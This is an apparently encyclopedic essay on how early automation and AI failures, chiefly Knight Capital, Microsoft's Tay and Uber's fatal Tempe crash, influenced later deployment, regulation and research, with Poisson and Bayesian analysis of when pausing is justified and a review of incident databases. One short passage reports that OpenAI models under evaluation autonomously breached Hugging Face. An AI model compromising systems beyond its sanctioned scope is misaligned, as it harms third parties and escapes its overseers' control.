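# How single early AI failures have shaped later deployment, regulation and research

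## What a single early failure is and what effects it may have

Companies, regulators and researchers often cite one early failure to explain their decisions about an automated technology. When a firm withdraws a chatbot or a legislature passes a law, the people responsible name a particular crash, breach or trading loss as their reason. It is harder to establish whether the failure had that influence, because the change might have happened anyway, and people remember some failures because a change followed them.

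Some people fear that a single early failure will end useful work or lead to rules out of proportion to the danger. Others think that people discover a new technology's weak points only when it fails, so safety rules could hardly come about any other way.

### Incidents and single early failures

An incident is an event in which an AI or automated system caused, or nearly caused, harm in the world. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how incidents shape regulation, uses almost the same definition for AI. But Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), use the word only for events that led to actual harm and call near misses "hazards". Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, include near misses only if something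 outside the system averted the harm, so they would count a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), no definition was generally accepted as of July 2025.

The choice of reading makes little difference for the best-known cases. Perset and Aranda treat financial loss as harm to property and hate speech as a breach of fundamental rights, so a trading disaster and an abusive chatbot are both incidents even on the narrow reading. Failures of hospital software are harder to classify, because doctors may reject a system over delays or errors they caught in time.

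A single early failure is one identifiable incident, early in a technology's use, that people say prompted later decisions, though they may be wrong. "Early" also has to be defined loosely. For example, automated trading was already widespread when the broker Knight Capital failed in 2012, but the rule Knight broke had been in force for only about a year.

### The main cases

In 2003, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles switched off a new computer system for entering and checking doctors' orders after its physicians objected. This was an early case of a hospital withdrawing clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about individual patients.

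On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital's order-routing software sent millions of unintended orders into the US stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These figures come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm.

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from the young people who talked to it, and within hours Tay was repeating some users' racist and antisemitic statements (Rotner, Hodge and Danley, *AI Fails*, 2020). Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

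On 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, with or without a human ready to take over. A human operator was in the driver's seat, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

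On 21 July 2026, OpenAI said that its own models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). According to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026), OpenAI had been evaluating two models, one of them unreleased, and they compromised the platform autonomously.

### Why systems that do not learn belong in the history

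Knight's router followed rules that programmers had written and learned nothing from data, and it would probably not count as AI under European Union law. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems that execute operations automatically on rules defined solely by people. They include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which draw conclusions about a patient from knowledge that doctors encoded by hand. The law therefore counts only some kinds of hand-written software as AI, and older clinical systems could be included or excluded.

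People who collect failures tend to define AI less strictly. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, is based on the view that no clear line separates algorithms from intelligence. It lists the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes (CNBC, *The lasting impact of the 2010 flash crash*, 2014). Rotner and colleagues deliberately include simpler automation in the term "AI" because they think its lessons still apply.

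Definitions of AI are loose, but a better reason to include older software is that the response to a failure depends little on whether people wrote the software's rules or it learned them from data. Regulators had to decide who was responsible for Knight's losses and what controls to require, and they face the same decisions when a language model fails. The older cases have also had time to play out. Cedars-Sinai's withdrawal was more than twenty years ago, whereas the Hugging Face breach has had only months to have any effect.

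The likeness is weakest in how the systems can be repaired. Knight could trace its loss to old code on one server and delete that code. Rotner and colleagues note that in more advanced systems the data and models keep changing, and even designers may not know which factors drive a decision. After such a system fails, nobody may be sure what to fix, which makes keeping it switched off more tempting than it was for Knight's router.

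### Three possible effects and how to test them

Closing off learning means ending or restricting a system so that its makers and others stop finding out how it works and fails. A project that ended without a successor, and whose data nobody outside ever saw, would be evidence that a failure had this effect. There would be evidence against it if the same firm or a rival resumed the work under another name, or if an investigation taught people more than further months of ordinary use would have. One also has to look beyond the withdrawn product. When Microsoft took Tay down, it wrote that the chatbot would return only when the company was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. But some 40 million people in China were using Microsoft's XiaoIce chatbot at the time, so the company was still learning about chatbots, though probably not about hostile users on an American social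 network.

Over-correction is a response whose cost, including benefits lost, exceeds the harm it can be expected to prevent. Let *C* be the cost of carrying out the response, *B* the benefits that people lose because the technology arrives later or does less, and *H* the expected harm prevented. The response over-corrects if

*C* + *B* > *H*, where *H* = *n* × *d* × *h*.

Here *n* is the exposure, or amount of use the response covers (miles, orders, patients, conversations), *d* is the fall in the chance of failure per unit of use, and *h* is the average harm per failure.

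An example from aviation illustrates *H*. Lupo reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel, introduced language tests for pilots and controllers because of seven accidents between 1976 and 2001 that killed 1,460 people. That is about 58 deaths a year, the most the tests could have prevented at the traffic levels of those years. Whether preventing those deaths justified testing aviation staff around the world depends on *C*, for which Lupo gives no figure.

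*B* is usually the disputed term. In Senate testimony on Tempe, the NTSB reported 36,560 US road deaths in 2018 and said that automation could reduce such deaths significantly. A halt to testing leads to more deaths if it delays safer cars, but very little is lost if the halted system was never going to become safer than a human driver. The test also concerns expected outcomes, so hindsight can mislead. A decade with few failures after a new rule may mean that the rule worked or that the danger was always small. If failures fell among the firms that a rule covers but not among similar firms outside it, that would be much better evidence that the rule prevented something. If the rule imposed heavy costs for controls that firms already had, that would suggest over-correction.

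Redirected research is a change in what researchers study that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the failure. Earlier papers, grants or conference calls on the same problem count against such a change, as does growth that continues at the same pace after the failure. A jump in work on the particular fault that the incident exposed, with little movement in neighbouring topics, counts in favour. Mentions alone are weak evidence, because a famous failure is a handy opening example even for work that would have been done anyway. The University of Oxford's *When AI Goes Bad*, a web page of case studies for people who write codes of ethics, lists Tay first, with the text still to come.

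### The missing comparison and the choice of cases

All three claims compare what happened with what would have happened without the failure, which nobody can observe. For example, there is no history of automated driving without the Tempe crash to compare with the actual one.

Dated documents can rule out some explanations. If a draft law or research plan existed before a failure, the failure did not produce it, although it may have hurried it along or changed its terms. The SEC penalised Knight under a rule that obliges brokers with direct market access to keep controls against erroneous orders. The SEC had proposed that rule in January 2010, before the flash crash that May, and adopted it in November 2010, 21 months before Knight's loss, so neither event produced it. Either event could still have affected how strictly the SEC applied the rule or what it wrote next, but the dates don't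 show how much.

Atherton and McGregor warn that an institution's own documents can be authoritative about what it did and still describe who was responsible in a way that protects the institution. Microsoft's post, for example, is good evidence that the company withdrew Tay but weaker evidence of why.

The other obstacle is selection. Suppose that a technology fails 500 times and that five of the failures lead to new rules. A historian who starts from the rules will find a failure behind each one and may conclude that failures produce rules, although only one in a hundred did. The real proportion is probably even smaller. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives, in different places, figures of about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards detected in the news each day, and very few of these can have changed a law. The choice of which events to treat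 as failings also shapes later rules because, as the University of Oxford page points out, codes and laws develop in response to past failings.

The remedy is to compare famous failures with similar ones that drew little notice. In automated trading, for example, Min and Borch note that smaller flash crashes kept happening after 2010. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, cite the plunge in Japanese and US shares on 5 August 2024. They found it missing from AI incident databases, although the International Monetary Fund linked it to algorithmic trading. If firms and regulators made the same changes after obscure failures as after famous ones, fame had little effect. If they acted only after the famous ones, attention probably mattered, though the obscure failures may have been smaller or easier to absorb. Famous failures can also happen too close together to study separately.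 The Independent counted three high-profile trading disasters, including Knight's, in little more than four months of 2012, and it seems hard to separate the effect of one from the effects of the other two.

### Lupo's argument from older technologies

Lupo makes the broadest case for the influence of failures, describing the history of high-tech regulation as "a path studded with incidents". Complex technology has weak points that its designers cannot foresee, and trade secrecy hides its workings from everyone else. An accident reveals both, regulators learn from it, and rules follow. How strongly regulators respond depends on the loss of life, the media coverage and experts' role in spreading information. Lupo expects AI to follow the same course.

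The examples support this unevenly. Road safety policy in the United States shifted from preventing collisions to "crashworthiness", the use of seat belts, airbags and similar devices to protect people when collisions happen. Lupo attributes the shift partly to road deaths, which had reached about 50,000 a year in 1966, and no single crash caused it. ICAO's language programme drew on seven accidents and began in 2008, seven years after the last of them. Lupo names nuclear power as another industry with this history, but cites other scholars for it rather than working through a case.

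Two industrial disasters are closer to cases of one failure leading to one result. Lupo says the 1976 release of dioxin from a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, gave a fundamental push to Europe's Seveso Directive on dangerous substances. After 167 people died on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, Britain moved responsibility for offshore safety from its Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, to separate safety from production goals. It then required a safety case based on risk analysis for every offshore facility. But Norway's existing regime inspired the British one, so the disaster may have influenced the timing of the reform more than its design.

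Lupo's history is based on a review of existing publications. Such a review can show that accidents preceded rules in several industries and collect cases in which the link is well documented. It cannot show what share of accidents lead to rules, because scholars who write about accidents and regulation mostly choose accidents that mattered. Lupo also does not compare the famous accidents with ignored ones, so the review cannot show whether the rules would have come anyway. Aviation's record is similarly limited as evidence about single failures. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which the AI Incident Database attributes partly to the industry's habit of examining its own failures, but that habit covers decades of investigations.

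In Lupo's account of AI, the rules only loosely match the record of incidents. Autonomous vehicles made up 8.72 per cent of the incidents in one database, among the largest shares, but were absent from the high-risk list in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. (The EU regulates vehicle safety under separate law, which may explain the gap.) Courts and justice agencies accounted for only 11 incidents in another database, yet the proposal strictly regulated several of their uses of AI. Lupo describes a rush to regulate AI before the evidence from incidents was available. He suggests that the dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, may have helped to put such tools on the list, but says he cannot assess how much incidents in government influenced the Commission.

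## What one failure can show, and when stopping is justified

Lupo's argument assumes that regulators learn something from an accident. One accident is poor evidence of how often a system fails, because safe and dangerous systems can both have one, but it can be very good evidence of how a system fails. If a car does not brake for someone crossing mid-block because its software makes no provision for such people, one death is enough to establish that every car with that software has the fault.

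After an early failure, people often confuse evidence of a specific fault with evidence of how dangerous the technology is overall. Some treat a vivid account of what went wrong as proof that the technology is more dangerous than what it replaces. Others dismiss the fault because one death is not statistically significant. The Tempe death is a convenient case for separating the two, since driving exposure is measured in miles and the death rate of human drivers is well known.

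### One death and its denominator

Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If μ is the number of events expected over some amount of use, the probability of exactly *k* events is μ^*k* e^(−μ) / *k*!. After one event, the exact 95 per cent interval for μ runs between two limits:

- At the lower limit, the chance of one or more events is only 2.5 per cent: 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, which gives μ ≈ 0.025.
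- At the upper limit, the chance of one event or none is only 2.5 per cent: e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025, which gives μ ≈ 5.57.

If Uber's self-driving cars had driven 3 million miles, one death gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles, with the upper limit 220 times the lower one. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of about 1.18 in 2015, so Uber's cars could have been slightly safer than human drivers or more than 150 times as dangerous.

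The figure of three million miles is about right. Uber had logged over 2 million autonomous miles by January 2018, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Uber Selects NVIDIA Technology to Power Its Self-Driving Fleets* (2018). The chipmaker Nvidia said at the time that the cars had driven a million miles in the past 100 days (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia partners with Uber, Volkswagen in self-driving technology*). At that pace they would have reached roughly 2.7 to 3 million by the crash on 18 March. Streetsblog California's *If Self-Driving Cars Aren’t Safer Than Human Drivers* (2018) dated the 2 million mark to September 2017, which would imply nearly 4 million by the crash. But according to Transport Topics' *Uber’s Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles*, the cars drove their first million miles in the programme's first year, which ended around that same September.

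Waymo, Alphabet's automated driving company, had driven more than 5 million miles on public roads by early 2018, according to Beebom's *Waymo Racks Up 5 Million Miles*. Uber's miles bring the total to at least 8 million.

| Miles counted | Best estimate (deaths per 100 million miles) | 95% interval | Chance of at least one death at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (roughly Uber's last 100 days) | 100 | 2.5 to 557 | 1.2% |
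| 2 million | 50 | 1.3 to 279 | 2.3% |
| 3 million (Uber's approximate total) | 33 | 0.84 to 186 | 3.5% |
| 8 million (Uber and Waymo) | 12.5 | 0.32 to 70 | 9.0% |

The human rate of 1.18 falls inside the interval for 3 million miles but outside it for 2 million. The threshold is about 2.1 million, not far below Uber's real total. Even at 3 million, the conclusion depends on how an analyst allots a 5 per cent risk of error. An analyst who tests only whether the cars were worse than human drivers will conclude that they were, because 3.5 per cent is less than 5. One who splits the 5 per cent between "worse" and "better", as the interval does, will not. Three days after the crash, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith wrote in *Uber's fatal crash* (2018) that the death "may not tell us much statistically, but neither is it reassuring".

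Which miles belong in the denominator depends on what one wants to know. Uber's own miles are right for judging Uber, because adding those of a better programme, Waymo's, would make a bad one look safer. But singling out Uber after the death biases the estimate, because people would have singled out whichever company had the first death. Uber also kept changing its software, so its early miles may be poor evidence about the version that was driving in Tempe. If only the last million miles count, the whole interval for Uber's death rate lies above the human rate. All of Uber's miles had an operator on board, so its rate reflects the car and operator together. The national human rate includes driving on highways and in snowstorms, which Uber excluded from its Tempe tests.

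Within days of an Uber driverless car killing a pedestrian, engineers were struggling to work out what one death could show. In *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, posted to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2018) rejected with 99.998 per cent confidence the hypothesis that Uber's cars were as safe as human drivers. He based this on 485,000 miles of driving, a correspondent's figure for all driverless testing in California in 2017, although the death happened in Arizona. His percentage also matches the calculation for two deaths, when for one death it should have been about 99.4 per cent.

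A record without deaths would have been no more conclusive at this stage. When Uber passed its first million miles, Missy Cummings, a roboticist at Duke University, cited an estimate by RAND, a US research institute, that self-driving cars should drive 275 million miles without a death before anyone treats them as verified (Government Technology). The figure follows from the same distribution. With no deaths in *E* miles, the 95 per cent upper limit on the death rate is about 3/*E*. Setting that limit equal to the human rate, about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, gives roughly 275 million miles. In July 2018 Waymo's whole fleet was driving 25,000 miles a day (Fortune, 2018), so it would have needed about thirty years to cover that distance.

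Most AI systems have no measure of use comparable to a car's mileage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that reported incidents can rise because a system has become more dangerous, because more people use it or because people report incidents more readily, and that incident databases alone cannot separate these causes. For automated cars, they could divide incidents by the miles that companies report to California. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the number of people who had starred eight software repositories on GitHub, giving older stars less weight. It is even harder to calculate a rate from one abusive chatbot conversation if the chatbot's maker does not publish how many conversations it had.

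### How an optimist and a sceptic should move

People do not come to a failure without opinions, and Bayesian statistics describes how far one event should shift them. Suppose that someone's uncertainty about the death rate, in deaths per 100 million miles, follows a gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/*b*, and the person reasons as if they had already seen *a* deaths in *b* hundred million miles. After *k* real deaths in *E* hundred million miles, the mean becomes

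(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *E*).

For Uber, *k* = 1 and *E* = 0.03. Each of the three hypothetical people below holds the same prior opinion about Uber as about all test cars.

| | Prior opinion, as imagined evidence | Expected rate before | After 1 death in 3 million miles | After 1 death in 8 million miles | Belief that the cars beat human drivers, before and after (3 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
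| Optimist | 2 deaths in 400 million miles | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 95% → 85% |
| Undecided | half a death in 50 million miles | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 72% → 26% |
| Sceptic | 2 deaths in 10 million miles | 20 | 23 | 17 | 0.6% → 0.05% |

The undecided person changes their view the most and concludes that the cars are probably worse than human drivers. The optimist raises the estimated risk by half but still trusts the cars, because the optimist's prior belief counts as much as 400 million miles of driving, compared with only 3 million real miles. That confidence must come from something other than road testing, since no company had driven close to 400 million miles by 2018.

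The sceptic had expected 0.6 deaths in Uber's 3 million miles, so one death barely changes the sceptic's estimate of the death rate. Over the combined 8 million miles, the sceptic had expected 1.6 deaths and saw one, so the estimate falls. A critic of automated cars can therefore think slightly better of them after the same death, because the critic also learned about millions of miles without one. People whose views move further apart when they argue about a first failure are not necessarily being unreasonable.

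### Learning from samples of one

This arithmetic leaves out how the woman in Tempe died. The NTSB found that Uber's system never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the company had not corrected the fault.

Once investigators know how a failure happened, they can also estimate its rate from the conditions that produced it. A death like this one requires a person crossing mid-block, software that misjudges where the person is going and an operator who is looking away. Each of these is much more common than a death. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. With good figures for how often each condition occurs,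 investigators could multiply them to get a far narrower range than the Poisson interval. The estimate would cover only this kind of failure, and they would have to allow for any tendency of the conditions to occur together.

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) gave a general account of how organisations learn from very few events. They argued that an organisation can learn more from each event by examining aspects beyond the final outcome and by collecting interpretations from people who want different things from it. It can also simulate experience by studying events that nearly happened or might have happened. But they cautioned that an organisation needs its members' interpretation of an event to be both shared and correct, and that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. The Tempe crash could be interpreted in at least two ways, since the NTSB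 named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing one. A company that looked only at the operator's distraction would have left its software unchanged.

Uber had evidence of near misses well before the fatal crash. In 2017 the company was counting "harmful" events, those that might have injured somebody, as Anand reported in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, warned senior managers by email that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, according to Fortune (2018). According to Smart Cities Dive, he also wrote that the cars were "hitting things every 15,000 miles" and that Uber had been slow to investigate several accidents, including one in which a car drove along a sidewalk.

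One collision every 15,000 miles would come to about 200 in 3 million miles, enough to narrow the Poisson interval to about 15 per cent either side of the estimate. Counting near misses therefore solves much of the problem of small numbers, but the count depends on how they are defined. The NTSB's summary of Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode from September 2016 until the Tempe crash, or about one every 80,000 miles. Miller was probably counting minor damage that the records left out.

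The kind of event matters as well as the number. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes, another vehicle hit Uber's car, usually from behind. An engineer with only those records might have worried that the cars braked too readily, and Uber did suppress emergency braking for one second because it feared false alarms. The death suggested the opposite problem, that the car didn't brake readily enough. March and colleagues similarly found near misses ambiguous, since a narrow escape can be evidence that disaster was close or that the safeguards worked.

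Simulated experience has the opposite weakness, because engineers can rehearse only what they think of. According to Waymo (2017), the company had staged 20,000 scenarios on a private track by November 2017, including people jumping out of canvas bags. After the crash, Uber replayed the event in simulation with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the fault the crash exposed, but no evidence about faults that had not yet appeared.

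### A rule for pausing

A company or regulator who stops a system after a failure gains in two ways. The system does no harm while it is off, and people may learn how to make it safer. Let *A* be the harm avoided during the pause and *V* the value of what people learn because of it. Together they make up *H* in the test for over-correction, so the pause is justified if

*A* + *V* > *B* + *C*,

where *B* is again the benefits lost and *C* the cost of the response.

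The terms on the left have the same form as before. *A* is the use forgone during the pause, times the failure rate, times the average harm per failure. If people switch to a substitute, only the difference in harm counts, so *A* is negative when the substitute is more dangerous. *V* is the later use to which the lessons apply, times the resulting fall in the failure rate, times the average harm per failure. It excludes lessons that people would have learned with the system still running.

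Uber's pause lasted nine months, during which its cars would have driven about 2.8 million miles at 10,000 miles a day. The pause avoided 0.02 deaths on the optimist's updated estimate and 0.6 on the sceptic's. Even the top of the Poisson interval is only about five. Nobody lost a ride, because Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017. So *A* was small, *B* consisted almost entirely of any delay to safer cars in the future, and whether the pause was justified depends on *V* and the length of that delay.

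Uber's nine-month pause probably delayed automated cars very little, because Uber was only one of several companies developing them. Waymo kept driving, and its total rose from 5 million miles in early 2018 to 8 million in July. A ban on all testing could have caused a much longer delay. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, a blog essay, estimates that deploying very safe automated cars a year later would result in 10,000 to 20,000 additional deaths in the United States, and a day later in 30 to 80. By that estimate, delaying the whole technology by even one day would have caused more deaths than Uber's pause could plausibly have prevented. A nine-month pause could therefore have been justified for Uber but an over-correction for the whole industry.

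The essay's figures also assume that the safe cars would arrive. *My Automated Vehicle Safety Prediction for 2024* (2023), by a critic of the industry, complained that companies were claiming to save lives when they had less than a tenth of the miles needed to support the claim. *Selling AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says talk of lives saved by automation has crowded out discussion of other ways to prevent road deaths. If cheaper measures could save some of the same people, *B* is smaller.

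As for *V*, Uber changed the software to predict that a pedestrian might cross mid-block and to brake immediately in an emergency. It also put a second person back in each car. Some of this did not require stopping every car for nine months. Uber had moved from two operators to one only in the autumn of 2017 and could have reversed that within days. A pause should be judged against the best narrower measure, because almost any pause looks good compared with carrying on with a known fault. But in March 2018 Uber did not yet know exactly what the fault was, so it could not tell which narrower measure would be enough.

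Each further month of a pause needs its own justification, because the most useful lessons tend to come early while the harm from delay keeps growing. A pause that was right at first becomes an over-correction once the repairs are in place and careful driving would teach people at least as much as further waiting. It helps to decide in advance what would end the pause. Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety did this after the Tempe crash, when she asked for a halt to further loosening of the rules until the NTSB issued its recommendations, as Streetsblog California reported. The recommendations took twenty months, so even a pause with a clear end can be long.

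### RAND's model of early and late deployment

Four months before the Tempe crash, RAND had published the best-known attempt to put numbers on *B*. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared letting consumers have automated cars when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the comparison with two scenarios:

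| | Early deployment | Late deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Cars reach consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars improve quickly and are about 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves simulated 500 futures with different assumptions. Early deployment saved more lives in most of these futures over the short term and in all of them over the long term.

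That unanimity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all 500 futures came from one model. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, say plainly that it does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Users supply those figures, and the model works out the deaths that follow. The most important assumption is that cars get safer faster when more of them are on the road. If developers can learn as much from small test fleets and simulation, waiting costs much less. The early policy also needs somebody to know when a car is 10 per cent better than a human driver. By the Poisson arithmetic, showing that from deaths alone would take roughly 20 billion miles, and RAND acknowledged that no accepted method existed. (Kalra's husband was president of an automated vehicle company, Nuro, at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that it had no influence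 on the work.)

Neither scenario happened. Consumers could not buy such a car in 2020, and the strongest safety record today belongs to Waymo, which runs its own fleet. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than its benchmark for human drivers.

Kalra herself warned that a backlash against one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life of all, so she thought the right moment was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND's two totals give a rough idea of how likely such a backlash would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose that early deployment has a probability *q* of causing a crash that ends automated driving for good, before it has saved anyone, and otherwise saves 1.1 million lives, while waiting saves 580,000. Early deployment is still better if (1 − *q*)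 × 1.1 million is more than 580,000, which is true for any *q* below about 47 per cent. If the backlash only pushed the cars back to the late schedule, early deployment would do no worse than waiting. The threshold is high because the two totals are so far apart. In futures where the early and late policies save nearly the same number of lives, a small chance of a permanent halt would be enough to favour waiting.

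## Which failures are noticed, investigated and recorded

A failure of an automated system can provoke a backlash only if people hear about it, and most failures probably never become public. Someone has to notice that something went wrong, report it, establish that the system caused it and keep a record that others can find. If half of the remaining failures were lost at each of these four steps, only one in sixteen would end up on record. The recorded failures would also be unrepresentative, because a pedestrian's death is much harder to overlook than a wrongly rejected job application.

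### What the AI Incident Database records

In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2021) presented the AI Incident Database as AI's counterpart to aviation's accident records. He hoped product managers and engineers would search it for relevant incidents before building a product. A company about to launch automatic translation, for example, could find the case of a man police arrested after a social network translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Members of the public submit links to published reports, mostly news articles, which editors review and group by event.

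In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025. They accept the common criticism that news articles rarely contain enough technical detail to help an engineer avoid repeating a mistake.

A few people supply most of the entries. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that the top seven submitters, one of them labelled "anonymous", accounted for 70 per cent of the incidents in May 2024. The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times were the largest sources of reports. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time. The number of articles is therefore a poor measure of public interest, although McGregor had intended it as one. He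 expected the entry on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to grow from 18 reports to thousands, but by 2025 no incident had more than 58.

Abraham and colleagues could check the database against a better record because California requires companies that test automated cars to report every collision within ten days. Between 2019 and early 2025, the database never showed more than four incidents involving automated cars in a month, while California's reports reached 22. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. Shifting one series by a few months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to no more than 0.20. Some mismatch is expected because journalists ignore minor collisions and the database includes a few incidents outside California. But the crash reports also had turning points in early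 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 that did not appear in the database.

### Who answers for a failure

Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that contain an official response, which they define as a public acknowledgement by the organisation allegedly responsible. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports, covering 48 incidents, or 5 per cent of the total. Only five met the editors' definition. They included Microsoft's post about Tay, a report on a security robot that had hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre, and Google's statement about its Gemini chatbot, which had generated images of racially diverse Nazis. The organisations promised to improve but did not say what they had learned or would do differently.

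Other companies commented only when journalists or regulators asked them, and they often blamed someone else. The publisher of Sports Illustrated, accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, said an outside supplier had provided the articles. Many of the remaining tagged reports recorded the reactions of victims, parents and legislators.

Richards and colleagues found that incidents drew a response more often when neither the developer nor the deployer was known than when a single organisation had both developed and deployed the system. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4 per cent of the total but 29 per cent of those with a response. Those involving a single organisation made up about 45 per cent of the total but only 33 per cent of those with a response. By these figures, about 15 per cent of the first group and 4 per cent of the second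 drew a response. Timing may explain part of the gap, because four-fifths of the incidents in the first group involved deepfakes, and deepfake incidents surged in 2023, just as the editors began tagging.

In one of these cases, AI-generated nude images of female students were said to have circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, in 2023. Police recovered no images, so they could hardly trace who had made them. Parents still organised, a 14-year-old student lobbied in Washington, and New Jersey committed to drafting new laws. Two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill against such images, but the bill already existed, so the incident can have affected only its timing and support. Richards and colleagues suggest that people mobilised because the victims had no legal remedy. If so, an incident can have political effects even when nobody has established exactly what happened.

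The evidence about which victims get a substantial response is thinner. When Tay abused users, Microsoft published a blog post, but when another of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened an official inquiry within a month. This compares only two incidents at one company. Richards and colleagues also found seven incidents in which a company's system had harmed its users and there had been a response. In three, the authorities held the company to account, partly under existing trade and data laws. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial, such as a statement or the temporary removal of a feature. Having an applicable law seems to have mattered more than bad publicity.

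Richards and colleagues found almost no responses to some kinds of failure. They found none where another business had deployed a large technology company's language model. They found one to harm to the public by government bodies, when Detroit's police changed their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The database has no response to a Chicago case in which a man spent nearly a year in custody on a murder charge that relied on ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound. Prosecutors later dropped the case for lack of evidence. But a missing response tag doesn't prove that nobody responded, since submitters may not have found an article about it.

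### What aviation has that AI lacks

US airlines must report serious accidents, and the NTSB's investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence, so aviation does not depend on journalists for its facts. The NTSB cannot make rules or impose penalties, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* says this makes companies more willing to cooperate with it. These investigations have helped lower aviation's death rate. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, 2017 was the first year of the jet age in which nobody died in a commercial passenger jet crash.

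Aviation also collects reports of near misses. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than 2 million voluntary reports since 1975. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes names from the reports, and the regulator cannot normally use them to punish anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents had done no harm and less than 1 per cent had done major harm.

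AI failures receive investigations like aviation's only when they involve transport, as in the Tempe crash. Copying aviation's voluntary reporting system may not work either. US railways tried it, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part. AI developers also have reasons not to join, since they compete fiercely and guard the details of their models. Reporting systems also struggle to support both learning and punishment, because companies that expect a fine keep quiet. A harsh response to the first company that admits a failure could therefore discourage others from admitting theirs.

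### Whether organisations learn from accidents

A thorough investigation is of little use if the organisation doesn't change afterwards. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied accidents and less serious incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose past mishaps had varied causes later had fewer mishaps than airlines whose past mishaps were all alike. An executive told them about a pilot who took off without de-icing the plane and, within the same year, a maintenance crew that forgot to put covers back on the engines. Each looked like an individual's mistake, but when the airline considered them together, it found a common cause in a culture that prized on-time departures.

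Haunschild and Sullivan found that variety within accidents also helped airlines learn. A company that has had only one accident, and so can't compare it with another, may therefore learn more if that accident had six causes rather than one. The largest airlines didn't benefit from variety in their own mishaps and seemed to learn from the whole industry's experience instead.

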